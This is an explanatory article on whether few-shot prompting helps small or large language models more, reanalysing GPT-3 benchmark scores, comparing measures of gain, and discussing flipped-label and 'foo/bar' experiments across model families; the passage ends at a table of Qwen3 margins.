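# Does few-shot prompting help small or large language models more, and why can a smaller model outscore a larger one?

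## Few-shot gain, model size and what is being compared

In few-shot prompting, the prompt (the text given to a language model) contains a few worked examples of the task. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with the output that should follow it. A language model computes how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is after a given text, and it builds an answer one token at a time. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3, made few-shot prompting widely known.

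Published results disagree about whether few-shot prompting helps small or large models more. Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of prompts with demonstrations over prompts without them "often grows with model capacity", and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found larger gains in the larger members of a recent family of models that take images as well as text. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) and *TextReasoningBench* (2026) instead found larger gains in smaller models, and *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) found no steady trend with size within the Qwen family.

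This disagreement is partly about how models work, but it also comes from people using different definitions of "larger" and "gain".

### One task, three prompts

Suppose the task is to sort news headlines by topic. Here is the same question with zero, one and three demonstrations (the headlines are invented):

```
ZERO-SHOT
Give the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science.
Chipmaker doubles its quarterly profit ->

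ONE-SHOT
Give the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science.
Keeper saves two penalties in cup final -> Sports
Chipmaker doubles its quarterly profit ->

THREE-SHOT
Give the topic: World, Sports, Business or Science.
Keeper saves two penalties in cup final -> Sports
Probe finds ice beneath crater floor -> Science
Neighbours reopen border after ten years -> World
Chipmaker doubles its quarterly profit ->
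```

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the general form as a string of joined pieces:

prompt = instruction + demonstration 1 + … + demonstration *k* + question

When *k* = 0, the prompt contains only the instruction and the question. The prompt gets longer in proportion to *k*, so the amount of text a model can take at once limits *k*. GPT-3 could take 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 demonstrations.

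The model is the same in all three cases, because its weights, the numbers that training set, don't change. Fine-tuning, the older way of using examples, adjusts the weights, typically on thousands of examples or more, and so produces a different model. With few-shot prompting, only the input differs. If three lines each end in a single topic word, the model is more likely to end the fourth the same way. Without the demonstrations, the effect disappears. Researchers call the effect "in-context learning", though it is learning only in a loose sense.

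Write *S*(*k*) for a model's score on some test with *k* demonstrations in the prompt. The few-shot gain is then

*G*(*k*) = *S*(*k*) − *S*(0)

with everything else about the test held fixed. That last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because *S*(*k*) also depends on which demonstrations go into the prompt and on how the researchers choose *k*. Brown and colleagues drew a fresh random set of demonstrations for every test question and, where they had separate data to tune on, tried several values of *k* and kept the best. Wang and colleagues fixed ten sets in advance for each value of *k* and averaged over them. And sometimes the baseline moves too. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues used a different layout for the zero-shot prompt than for the few-shot one, so the difference between those two scores mixes the effect of the demonstrations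 with the effect of the layout.

### What makes one model larger than another

Model size is usually measured by the parameter count, the number of trained weights. Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. These are sibling models, meaning models of different sizes that one developer released or described as one family. The GPT-3 siblings share their data and most of their design, so they offer about as clean a comparison of sizes as the field has.

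Models in later families often differ in more than size. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes training Maverick partly by distillation, which here means training it to match the outputs of Behemoth, a much larger model in the same family. If Maverick does well on a test, its score may therefore reflect distillation as well as parameter count.

A second difference between models, separate from size, is whether they are instruction-tuned. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may well continue the zero-shot prompt above with another headline. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, and it is more likely to answer with a topic. The two can have the same number of parameters but very different values of *S*(0), which leaves very different amounts for demonstrations to add. The GPT-3 models of 2020 were base models. Most models that people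 use today are instruction-tuned, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B*, which covers the whole Gemma 4 family, lists both kinds. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one confounds size with tuning.

Model size also depends on which parameters are counted. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every weight helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Such models "decouple *total* from *active* parameters" (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active ones, while the older Llama 3.3 70B is dense. Scout is therefore the larger of the two by total parameters but much the smaller by active parameters. Dwivedi and Soni, who test both, list Scout as a 17-billion-parameter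 model.

The number of reversals, cases where the smaller of two sibling models scores higher, can depend on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. Gemma 4 includes a dense model with 12 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion in total, of which 3.8 billion are active. Google DeepMind gives scores for both on fourteen benchmarks, and the mixture-of-experts model is ahead on thirteen. All thirteen are reversals if size is measured in active parameters, because the mixture-of-experts model is then the smaller of the two. The only reversal by total parameters is on Tau2, where the dense model leads by 69.0% to 68.2%.

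Two measurements suggest that the effective size of a mixture-of-experts model usually lies between its active and total parameter counts. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. For a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, the error was 0.044. The trend for dense models of that family predicts 0.028 at the total size and 0.089 at the active size, so the model behaved like a dense one somewhat smaller than its total. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated size from how accurately models continue famous texts such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. On a scale fitted to dense models, the estimate for Scout is about 37 billion. These estimates are rough (the estimate for one model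 with 176 billion parameters was 302 billion), and Nikolić uses them only to derive lower bounds. Neither measurement involves demonstrations, so it would be a mistake to base claims about few-shot gains on these effective sizes.

Even a dense model's size can be counted in more than one way. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or 5.1 billion with its embeddings, which are large tables used only for quick lookups.

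Many commercial models have no published parameter count. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic model information, a category that includes size. (Google does publish sizes for Gemma, but not for its flagship Gemini models.) Names like "mini" suggest an order within one company's range, but they don't show how a model's size compares with another company's. Nikolić's lower bounds help only a little. He puts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 111 billion parameters or more, so it could be smaller or larger than an open model of 405 billion. When a study reports that demonstrations helped an open 8-billion model more than a closed commercial one, it is safe to conclude that they helped a weaker model more, but the study can't establish whether size is the reason.

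### When demonstrations put the smaller model ahead

"Which model gains more?" and "which model scores higher?" are separate questions, and a line of algebra connects them. With demonstrations, the smaller model is ahead when

*S*_small(*k*) > *S*_large(*k*)

Each score is a zero-shot score plus a gain, so this is the same as

*S*_small(0) + *G*_small > *S*_large(0) + *G*_large

and, after rearranging,

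*G*_small − *G*_large > *S*_large(0) − *S*_small(0)

The smaller model's *extra* gain has to exceed the larger model's zero-shot lead.

A finding that few-shot prompting helps small models more is no reason by itself to expect a small model to outscore a larger one, because the small model's extra gain must exceed the larger model's initial lead. In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 60% without demonstrations and a larger model from the same family scores 72%, a lead of 12 points. If three demonstrations add 17 points to the small model's score and 3 to the larger model's, the extra gain is 14 points and the small model finishes ahead, 77% to 75%. If they add 13 points to the small model's score instead, it still gains more than four times as much as the larger model but finishes behind, 73% to 75%.

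The condition also allows a reversal in which the small model doesn't improve. If demonstrations leave the small model at 60% and lower the large one from 72% to 58%, the small model's extra gain is again 14 points, entirely because the large model got worse. If the small model was already ahead without demonstrations, the lead on the right-hand side is negative, and demonstrations didn't cause the reversal, although they may preserve it.

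The result also depends on whether both models must use the same number of demonstrations, *k*. If each model can use its best *k*, including zero, a large model that demonstrations would harm can go without them, so its gain can't be negative on the data used to choose *k*. This rules out reversals that occur only because demonstrations lowered the large model's score, and leaves those where the small model improved or was already ahead without demonstrations. The same-*k* comparison is relevant to someone swapping models behind a fixed prompt, and the best-*k* comparison to someone deciding which model to buy.

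### Points, errors and odds

So far "gain" has meant percentage points. Other measures are just as reasonable, and they can reverse which model gained more. If a weaker model goes from 50% to 70% correct and a stronger one goes from 90% to 95%, the weaker model gains more percentage points (20 versus 5), but the stronger one eliminates a larger share of its errors (50% versus 40%).

| Measure of gain | Weaker model, 50% to 70% | Stronger model, 90% to 95% |
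|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added | 20 | 5 |
| Share of errors removed | 40% | 50% |
| Log-odds added | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The weaker model gains more in points, 20 against 5. But the stronger model's error rate falls by a larger fraction, from 10% to 5% (a 50% reduction), while the weaker model's falls from 50% to 30% (a 40% reduction). The third row uses odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The weaker model's odds rise from 1:1 to 7:3, a factor of 2.33, and the stronger model's rise from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11. The natural logarithms of those factors are 0.85 and 0.75, so the weaker model gains slightly more on this measure.

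The difference comes from headroom, the distance between a model's zero-shot score and the highest possible score. The weaker model has 50 points of headroom and the stronger one has 10, so no set of demonstrations could have given the stronger model a gain of 20 points. Dwivedi and Soni raise the possibility that a model that does well at zero-shot shows a small gain because it has little left to gain.

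Points are the right unit for the reversal condition, which compares raw scores. They are a poor measure of how well a model uses examples, because they favour whichever model started lower. The share of errors removed corrects for that, but it becomes overly sensitive near the top of the scale, where a few test questions with wrong answer keys can make up most of the remaining apparent errors. Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%. None of the three measures is correct in general. A claim that one model gained more is well supported when it holds on all of them. If it holds only in points, and the models have very different headroom, it is weak evidence about anything except headroom.

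Some papers report the change as a percentage of the starting score. *TextReasoningBench*, for example, reports a rise from 86.69 to 88.06 as 1.58%. That rise is 1.37 points, or about a tenth of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score.

### What a demonstration can do

A gain is a single number, and several different things can produce it. For present purposes there are three.

A demonstration can teach a model a rule. Suppose the answers in the headline task were arbitrary digits, with 3 for Sports and 1 for Science. A model couldn't get this mapping from its training, only from the headlines and digits paired in the prompt. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this "task learning".

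Examples in the prompt can also show the answer format, which here includes the task wanted, the labels allowed and the length of the answer. The model may be able to do the task and lack only this information. In LAMBADA, for example, many continuations of a passage are sensible, but only a single final word is accepted, and a prompt with no examples gives a base model no sign of that. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank sentences, each followed by its missing word, so that the demonstrations showed that the answer was exactly one word long. Pan and colleagues use the term "task recognition" for the case where a model identifies the task from the inputs and labels, without needing the correct pairing between them, and then relies on what it learned in training.

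Demonstrations can also bias a model's answers. If all three examples in the headline prompt had been about sport, the model might have become more likely to answer "Sports" to everything. Wang and colleagues balance the answers in their demonstrations partly so that such shifts aren't mistaken for improvement. Adding more examples isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) found that too many relevant examples lowered some models' scores on sorting software requirements.

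All three effects can occur within one prompt, and *G* measures only the net result. A model might get ten more questions right because the examples showed it the format and six fewer because they biased it towards the wrong label, for a gain of four. To separate the effects, researchers have to alter the demonstrations. Pan and colleagues, for instance, assign the labels at random, which removes the rule linking inputs to labels but keeps the format.

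## How the gain varied with size in the GPT-3 experiments

In 2020, researchers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task. Brown and colleagues tested whether demonstrations in the prompt could replace fine-tuning, and whether they would work better in larger models. They ran all eight GPT-3 models with no demonstrations, one demonstration, and a larger number *K*, set separately for each test. *K* was 5 for two of the reading-comprehension tests, 15 for LAMBADA, 32 for SuperGLUE (a set of eight language-understanding tests) and 100 for unscrambling words. On multiple-choice tests, a program selected the candidate answer that the model rated most probable. On the other tests, the models wrote out their answers.

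Because the gap between scores with and without demonstrations often widened with model size, Brown and colleagues thought larger models might be better at picking up a task from the prompt. They also plotted average scores over 42 tests, which rise faster with size in the few-shot setting than in the zero-shot setting, but warned that this average "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself".

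A table in the paper's appendix lists every model's score on every test, but not the gains. The gains below, and all average gains, are calculated from those scores.

### Two SuperGLUE tests with unusable zero-shot scores

On the SuperGLUE average, 32 demonstrations added 9.6 points to the smallest model's score and 15.0 to the largest model's. For the six models in between, in order of size, the gains were 8.8, 10.0, 10.4, 14.2, 11.3 and 12.5. The benefit appears large at every size and rises modestly and unevenly as models get larger, but most of it comes from two tests whose zero-shot scores are unreliable.

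One of them is WiC, which gives two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both. All eight models scored exactly 0 without demonstrations. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so a score of 0 can't measure how well a model understands words. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), which describes a new set of models covering GPT-3's range of sizes, called the WiC numbers "questionable" for this reason. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) put almost the same question to MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, but compared only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and the zero-shot score was 48.59%. The zeros for GPT-3 therefore probably come from the way the test was run. With demonstrations, the GPT-3 models scored between 49.8% and 55.3%, and the largest scored only 49.4% on the official test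 server, so there is no sign that they learned the task.

The other is CB, where the model reads a passage and labels a statement as true, false or neither. Without demonstrations, the smallest model scored 0 and the next six all scored below one third, the score expected from guessing.

The table below splits the SuperGLUE gain into the part from these two tests and the part from the other six. All figures are points on the SuperGLUE average, and the sum of the parts can differ from the total by 0.1 because of rounding.

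| Model | Total gain | From WiC and CB | From the other six tests | From one demonstration to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 9.6 | 10.5 | −1.0 | −4.2 |
| 350M | 8.8 | 9.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 760M | 10.0 | 10.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1.3B | 10.4 | 11.7 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| 2.7B | 14.2 | 10.9 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 6.7B | 11.3 | 9.9 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 13B | 12.5 | 10.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 175B | 15.0 | 10.0 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

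WiC and CB add roughly 10 points to the gain at every size. They make few-shot prompting look far more useful than it was, especially for small models, but they don't contribute to the gain's rise with size. Without these two tasks, the claim that larger models gain more looks stronger, because demonstrations slightly lowered the scores of the four smallest models and raised those of the four largest.

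As a second check, the last column uses the one-shot score as the baseline, which avoids the faulty zero-shot scores. Going from one demonstration to 32 lowered the smallest model's score by 4.2 points and raised the largest model's by 4.3. Between those two models, the change in score increased unevenly with size.

The gain rises less smoothly with model size than the endpoints suggest, though. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, accounts for 2.1 of the largest model's 4.9 points, partly because that model had an oddly low zero-shot score on it. Without BoolQ, the average gain on the remaining five tests is 4.6 points for the 2.7B model and 4.5 for the 175B model. SuperGLUE still shows a difference between models below and above about 2 billion parameters, but the order of the four larger models depends on which tests are in the average.

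### The average over the other tests

The table covers more than SuperGLUE. Excluding translation, which is scored on a different scale, it has 42 rows that give the share of questions answered correctly, presumably the same 42 used in the graph. Sixteen are tasks that Brown and colleagues made or collected to test whether a model could adapt on the spot: ten kinds of arithmetic, five kinds of word puzzle, and verbal analogies from an old American college entrance exam. The other 26, or 24 without WiC and CB, are existing language tests.

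On those 24 tests, the average gain rises with every step in size, from −0.6 points for the smallest model through 0.5, 1.6, 1.7, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.4 to 6.0 for the largest. Demonstrations lowered the smallest model's score on 13 of the 24 tests and the largest model's on only three. On the 16 made or collected tasks, the average gain is 0.1 points for the smallest model, 4.8 for the 6.7B model, 11.7 for the 13B model and 24.0 for the largest. These 16 tasks account for more than 60% of the largest model's gain in the 42-test average. That is a good reason to heed the warning about that graph, since its steepness depends heavily on how many arithmetic and anagram tasks it includes.

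The averages also don't show how often the largest of the eight models didn't gain the most on ordinary tests. It had the largest gain on 14 of the 16 made or collected tasks but on only nine of the 24 language tests. Nine is still well above the three expected if size made no difference. The smallest model had the largest gain on only one of the 40, the second round of ANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Every model scored close to chance on that round.

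One irregularity in the table affects the smallest model. On 15 of the 24 language tests its one-shot and few-shot scores are identical to the last decimal, while no other model has more than two such matches. Since the few-shot prompts should have held between 7 and 100 demonstrations, the few-shot column probably repeats one-shot results in those places. The trend doesn't rest on this model, because the average gain still climbs from 0.5 to 6.0 without it. (MultiRC, one of the SuperGLUE tests, has a similar fault: the zero-shot and one-shot scores are the same for all eight models.)

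So the GPT-3 data don't show the pattern found in some recent work, where demonstrations help the smallest models most. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* reports one such result. A model with 360 million parameters gained 14 to 21 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and false answers, while three models with 3 billion parameters gained less than 2 on average. But the paper measured the gain between two fine-tuned versions of each model, one tuned on prompts with two demonstrations and the other on prompts with none, whereas GPT-3's weights were the same in all three conditions. The paper concludes that tuning with demonstrations mostly made models dependent on having them.

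### Four tests, four patterns

On individual tests, the few-shot gain can rise with model size, peak at a middle size or stay at zero. The table gives the gain in points. It includes WebQuestions for comparison with TriviaQA, since both consist of factual questions that a model must answer from memory.

| Model | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Two-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
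| 125M | −20.7 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 350M | −13.9 | −0.5 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| 760M | 2.8 | 0.3 | 12.5 | 11.6 | 2.8 |
| 1.3B | −6.6 | 0.2 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| 2.7B | 11.0 | 0.1 | 11.0 | 16.9 | 7.8 |
| 6.7B | 8.8 | −0.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 9.4 |
| 13B | 8.8 | 0.4 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 40.1 |
| 175B | 10.2 | 0.4 | 6.9 | 27.1 | 23.1 |

LAMBADA is the clearest case of demonstrations harming small models and helping large ones. The two smallest models' scores fell sharply, the 1.3B model's also fell, and the largest model's rose by 10 points. Part of this pattern comes from a change of layout, because only the prompts with demonstrations used the fill-in-the-blank form. With a single demonstration in that form, all eight models did worse than with none. Brown and colleagues suggest that even the large models needed several examples to recognise the form. The difference between sizes remains when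 one demonstration is compared with fifteen, which keeps the layout constant. The extra demonstrations lowered the 350M model's score by 6.7 points and raised the score of each of the four largest models by between 12 and 17.

HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the best ending to a story or a set of instructions. Twenty demonstrations changed no GPT-3 model's score by more than half a point. Even the largest model had room to improve, since it scored 78.9% without demonstrations and people score 95.6%. The demonstrations probably helped little because the task requires only what a base model already does. The candidate endings are ordinary prose, the program only compares how probable they are, and there is no special answer format for the demonstrations to show. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports a larger gain for MT-NLG, which has three times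 as many parameters as the largest GPT-3 and went from 80.24% to 82.42%.

On TriviaQA, the gain peaks at 13B and then falls by more than half. The largest model had less room to improve, because it already got 64.3% right without demonstrations, but the 13B model also gained more by measures that allow for this. Demonstrations removed 27% of its errors, compared with 19% of the largest model's, and added 0.63 to its log-odds, compared with 0.32. On WebQuestions, the gain grows with each increase in model size and reaches 27.1 points. The demonstrations can't contain the facts needed to answer the next question, so in both tests they must be helping the model use what it already knows. Brown and colleagues think that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, may be unlike the text GPT-3 trained on. If so, even the largest model would still have something to learn from the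 prompt. If TriviaQA's answers are more familiar, a large enough model might produce them in the right form without demonstrations.

On two-digit addition, the gain peaks below the largest size for a simpler reason. The 13B model gained 40 points, from 15.4% to 55.5%, but the largest model started at 76.9% and could gain only 23 points before reaching 100%. On three-digit addition, the largest model gained more, rising 46.2 points (34.2% to 80.4%) against 7.0 for the 13B model (1.4% to 8.4%). The smaller models can barely do these sums even with examples, while the largest can do them but not reliably.

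This suggests that the same set of models could show either small or large ones gaining more, depending on how hard the questions are. A model gains little from demonstrations on a task it can't do at all or one it has almost mastered. The gain peaks somewhere between, and an easier test moves that peak towards smaller models. In a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, most models with 30 billion parameters or more already scored above 95% at naming colours and shapes in ordinary photographs, so demonstrations could add only a few points. In their model families too, the gain on a single task didn't always rise steadily with size.

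### The objections of 2020

In a post called *GPT-3*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) found the few-shot results unimpressive and argued that they showed little sign of a model learning as it went along. On the graph of SuperGLUE scores against the number of demonstrations, the first demonstration raises the score and the line is "pretty flat" after that. Nostalgebraist conceded that larger models gained more from additional examples on a puzzle about removing stray symbols from a word, but doubted that this revealed much about their understanding of language.

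The SuperGLUE scores support this observation. The largest model gained 15.0 points, 10.7 with the first demonstration and 4.3 with the next 31. But 7.8 of those 10.7 points come from WiC and CB, where the first demonstration mostly corrects a faulty zero-shot baseline. On the other six tests, the first demonstration adds 2.9 points to the overall average and the next 31 add 2.0. Each later example still adds much less on average than the first, but the first matters less than the graph suggests.

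nostalgebraist makes a sharper argument about arithmetic, asking what the fifty worked sums in each prompt could be for. If a model learned ordinary addition in training, it doesn't need examples to work out what a plus sign means. If it instead infers the meaning of the symbols from the prompt, as it would have to with an invented arithmetic, the examples matter, but this would be a general reasoning ability that few people expected of a language model. nostalgebraist's best guess is that Brown and colleagues meant that a model learns how to add in training and uses the examples to identify addition as the current task. But a model that can add shouldn't need fifty examples for that, since the fiftieth adds almost no information about the task beyond what the first forty-nine provide.

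This claim holds for two-digit addition. The largest model scored 99.6% with one example and 100% with fifty, while the 13B model dropped from 73.0% to 55.5%. The claim fails on harder sums, at least for the largest model, which improved from 65.5% to 80.4% on three-digit addition and from 14.0% to 25.5% on four-digit addition when the number of examples rose from one to fifty. Neither side's account predicts this very well. The extra examples helped a model that plainly already knew what addition was, and the scores don't show how.

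In the discussion after the post, nostalgebraist also objected that many curves of few-shot score against size had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters, well below the scores of fine-tuned models. Model size increases tenfold from 1.3B to 13B and about 13-fold from 13B to 175B, so a curve that isn't flattening should rise at least as much over the second step as over the first. On 17 of the 24 language tests, it rises less. The average few-shot score rose by 9.5 points over the first step and 5.2 over the second. On ReCoRD, another SuperGLUE test, the second step added 0.1 points, and on the middle-school half of RACE, a collection of English exams, it added nothing. The exceptions include MultiRC and all three rounds of ANLI, which nostalgebraist had listed among the flat curves.

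The objection is largely correct, but it concerns scores, not gains. Zero-shot scores also flattened, with their rise slowing from 6.7 points to 3.7, so the gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores kept growing, but more slowly. In reading comprehension, a flat score curve can reveal little about the gain, which averages 4.1 points at 1.3B, 4.6 at 13B and 5.1 at 175B across the six tests.

One reader replied that scores on several tests had jumped at the largest size after staying flat across many smaller sizes, and nostalgebraist answered that such jumps were noise. Noise doesn't explain the jump on the third round of ANLI, where the score rose from 34.5% to 40.2% and Brown and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.2 points. It is a much more plausible explanation for CB, which has 56 questions, each worth 1.8 points.

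In a later comment, nostalgebraist stood by most of the post, including the complaint that describing few-shot prompting as a kind of learning had confused people. But nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that the paper was about as uninteresting as a paper on the subject could be, reasoning that it is worth knowing what happens at such a scale even if nothing new happens.

### Where a smaller GPT-3 model scored higher

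Without demonstrations, the largest model scored lower than at least one smaller model on three of the 42 tests. The most striking case was BoolQ, where the 175B model scored 60.5%, below every model from 1.3B to 13B and 6.6 points below the 2.7B model, which scored 67.1%. With 32 demonstrations, the 175B model gained 17.0 points and the 2.7B model gained 3.2, which put the 175B model 7.2 points ahead.

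The low zero-shot score is probably a poor measure of how well the largest model reads. Zhang and colleagues note that both GPT-3 and their own models score about what a program would get by always giving the more common answer, so a slight bias towards "yes" or "no" could decide the result. MT-NLG also improved a lot on BoolQ with demonstrations, and *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* attributes this to the one-word answer format, which a model can learn only from examples.

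With demonstrations, the largest model scored lower than the smallest on only one of the 42 tests, the second round of ANLI. It scored 34.0% and the smallest scored 35.7%, where guessing would score about 33%. Among the other seven models, smaller ones outscored larger ones more often, and in several cases the demonstrations changed the order. On LAMBADA, the 1.3B model beat the 760M model by 63.6% to 60.4% without demonstrations but lost by 57.0% to 63.2% with them. On Winograd, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the 13B model beat the 2.7B model by 87.9% to 82.4% without demonstrations but lost by 82.4% to 84.3% with them. In both cases the smaller model improved by less than 3 points, and the order changed mostly because the larger model got worse.

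## Learning a rule from the examples, where larger models tend to gain more

Most of Brown and colleagues' tests of GPT-3 used tasks and labels that a model could know from its training, so a gain on them doesn't show that the model learned a rule from the prompt. To test for this, researchers change the labels so that the model's existing knowledge either contradicts the examples or doesn't help.

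### Flipped and unrelated labels

Here is one prompt with three sets of labels (the reviews are invented):

```
ORDINARY LABELS
A dull, lifeless film -> negative
Funny from start to finish -> positive
I left before the end ->

FLIPPED LABELS
A dull, lifeless film -> positive
Funny from start to finish -> negative
I left before the end ->

UNRELATED LABELS
A dull, lifeless film -> foo
Funny from start to finish -> bar
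I left before the end ->
```

With flipped labels, the demonstrations contradict the model's semantic prior (what it associates with the word "positive" from training). Researchers usually leave the answer key unchanged, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations gets marked wrong. On a task with two labels, a score near 100% means the model followed its prior, a score near 0% means it learned the flipped rule, and 50% means neither dominated.

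With "foo" and "bar", the prior is useless. Without demonstrations, a model can't know which of the two goes with praise, so on a balanced test it should score about 50% whatever its size. This makes the test unusually good for comparing gains. *S*(0) is the same for every model, so every model has the same headroom, and the few-shot gain is just the score minus 50. (Random labels, by contrast, mostly test whether the answer format is enough.)

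### The 2023 experiments

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, ran both tests on five model families, OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. The PaLM models had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the Flan-PaLM models were instruction-tuned versions of those three. The seven tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, separate subjective from objective sentences, sort questions by type, spot duplicate questions, decide whether one sentence follows from another, and detect hate speech. Each task had 100 test questions, and each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, drawn afresh for every test question.

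The flipped-label test averaged scores over six tasks, leaving out question types, which has six classes. Flipping every label in the prompt lowered the score of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, from 90.3% to 22.5%, which means it applied the flipped rule correctly 77.5% of the time. The small models' scores stayed fairly flat and in many cases never fell below 50%. An average over 600 questions has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance can't explain a difference this large. The small models outscored the large ones on the original answer key only because the large ones had learned the flipped rule from the prompt.

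Similarly, replacing the natural labels with the unrelated labels "foo" and "bar" reduced accuracy much more in the small models than in the large ones, which lost very little. Adding demonstrations also helped the larger models more in all three families where Wei and colleagues varied the number.

The size at which models began to learn the rule depended on the task. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM 8B and 62B scored around chance, while PaLM 540B scored well above it. For hate speech detection, the jump came at a smaller size, between 8B and 62B. On the two sentiment tasks, the subjectivity task and the question-type task, even small models could beat chance without many demonstrations.

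Another test used almost no language. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, and the label depended on whether their weighted sum, which the prompt didn't give, was above a threshold. The largest Codex model beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by at most 9. With 100 test questions, the standard error is about 5 points, so the smaller models may have learned nothing.

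### Why size isn't the whole explanation

The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, is an exception to the conclusion that large models can override their priors. When every label was flipped, its score fell only to about chance. Wei and colleagues therefore counted all the GPT-3 models as "small", including this one, which is nearly three times the size of PaLM 62B. That is a problem for their conclusion, because it is true by definition if a model counts as large only when it overrides its priors.

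A fair test needs models that differ only in size. PaLM is the only family in the study that clearly qualifies, because Google trained all three models on the same data in the same way. OpenAI hadn't published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so Wei and colleagues assumed an order. The lowest PaLM score with all labels flipped was 31%, so that model did learn the flipped rule, though less completely than text-davinci-002.

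Instruction tuning also changed the results without changing the parameter count. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 points and almost matched PaLM 62B, so tuning helped a model learn a new rule nearly as much as an eightfold increase in size did. With flipped labels, tuning made the models less likely to follow the examples, and no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that tuning improves a model's ability to learn a rule from the prompt but strengthens its semantic priors even more. This can't hold for every kind of instruction tuning, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned and followed the flipped labels most of the time.

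Later work on smaller models is less conclusive than its titles suggest. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters with up to eight demonstrations and concluded that models of this size can't override the meaning of their labels. The main evidence was a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which are never the same, so it would be zero for a model of any size.

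With eight demonstrations whose labels were flipped, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47.4% on film reviews, down from 90.4% with none. Across the five two-label tasks, it gave the flipped answer between 28% and 55% of the time. That resembles the largest GPT-3 model, which lost its prior without adopting the new rule. On the sentiment tasks, one flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. Wei and colleagues used 32, so the 8B model might have scored well below chance with that many. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) likewise found that a model needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt flipped sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

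*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) provides a direct counterexample, in which two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on one group of tasks. Their learning curves had the same general shape as the other models'. Both small models differ in design from the transformers that make up most language models.

### One family at four sizes

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, repeated the comparison within one model family, using the base versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models were given 12 demonstrations and had to tell apart two kinds of sentence, such as English and Spanish sentences, or sentences about animals and sentences about food.

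Instead of accuracy they measured a margin, the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the label that the demonstrations call for than the other label. A margin of 0 means no preference, and a margin of 1 means that the demonstrated label is 2.7 times as probable. With natural labels, the demonstrations and the word meanings push the same way, and with flipped labels they push in opposite directions. If *R* is the push from the demonstrations and *P* is the push from the word meanings, then

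natural margin = *R* + *P*

flipped margin = *R* − *P*

Half the sum of the two margins is therefore *R*, and half the difference is *P*.

| Model | Natural labels | Flipped labels | *R* (demonstrations) | *P* (word meaning) | "Foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 0.87 |
| 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 1.62 |
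| 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 2.43 |

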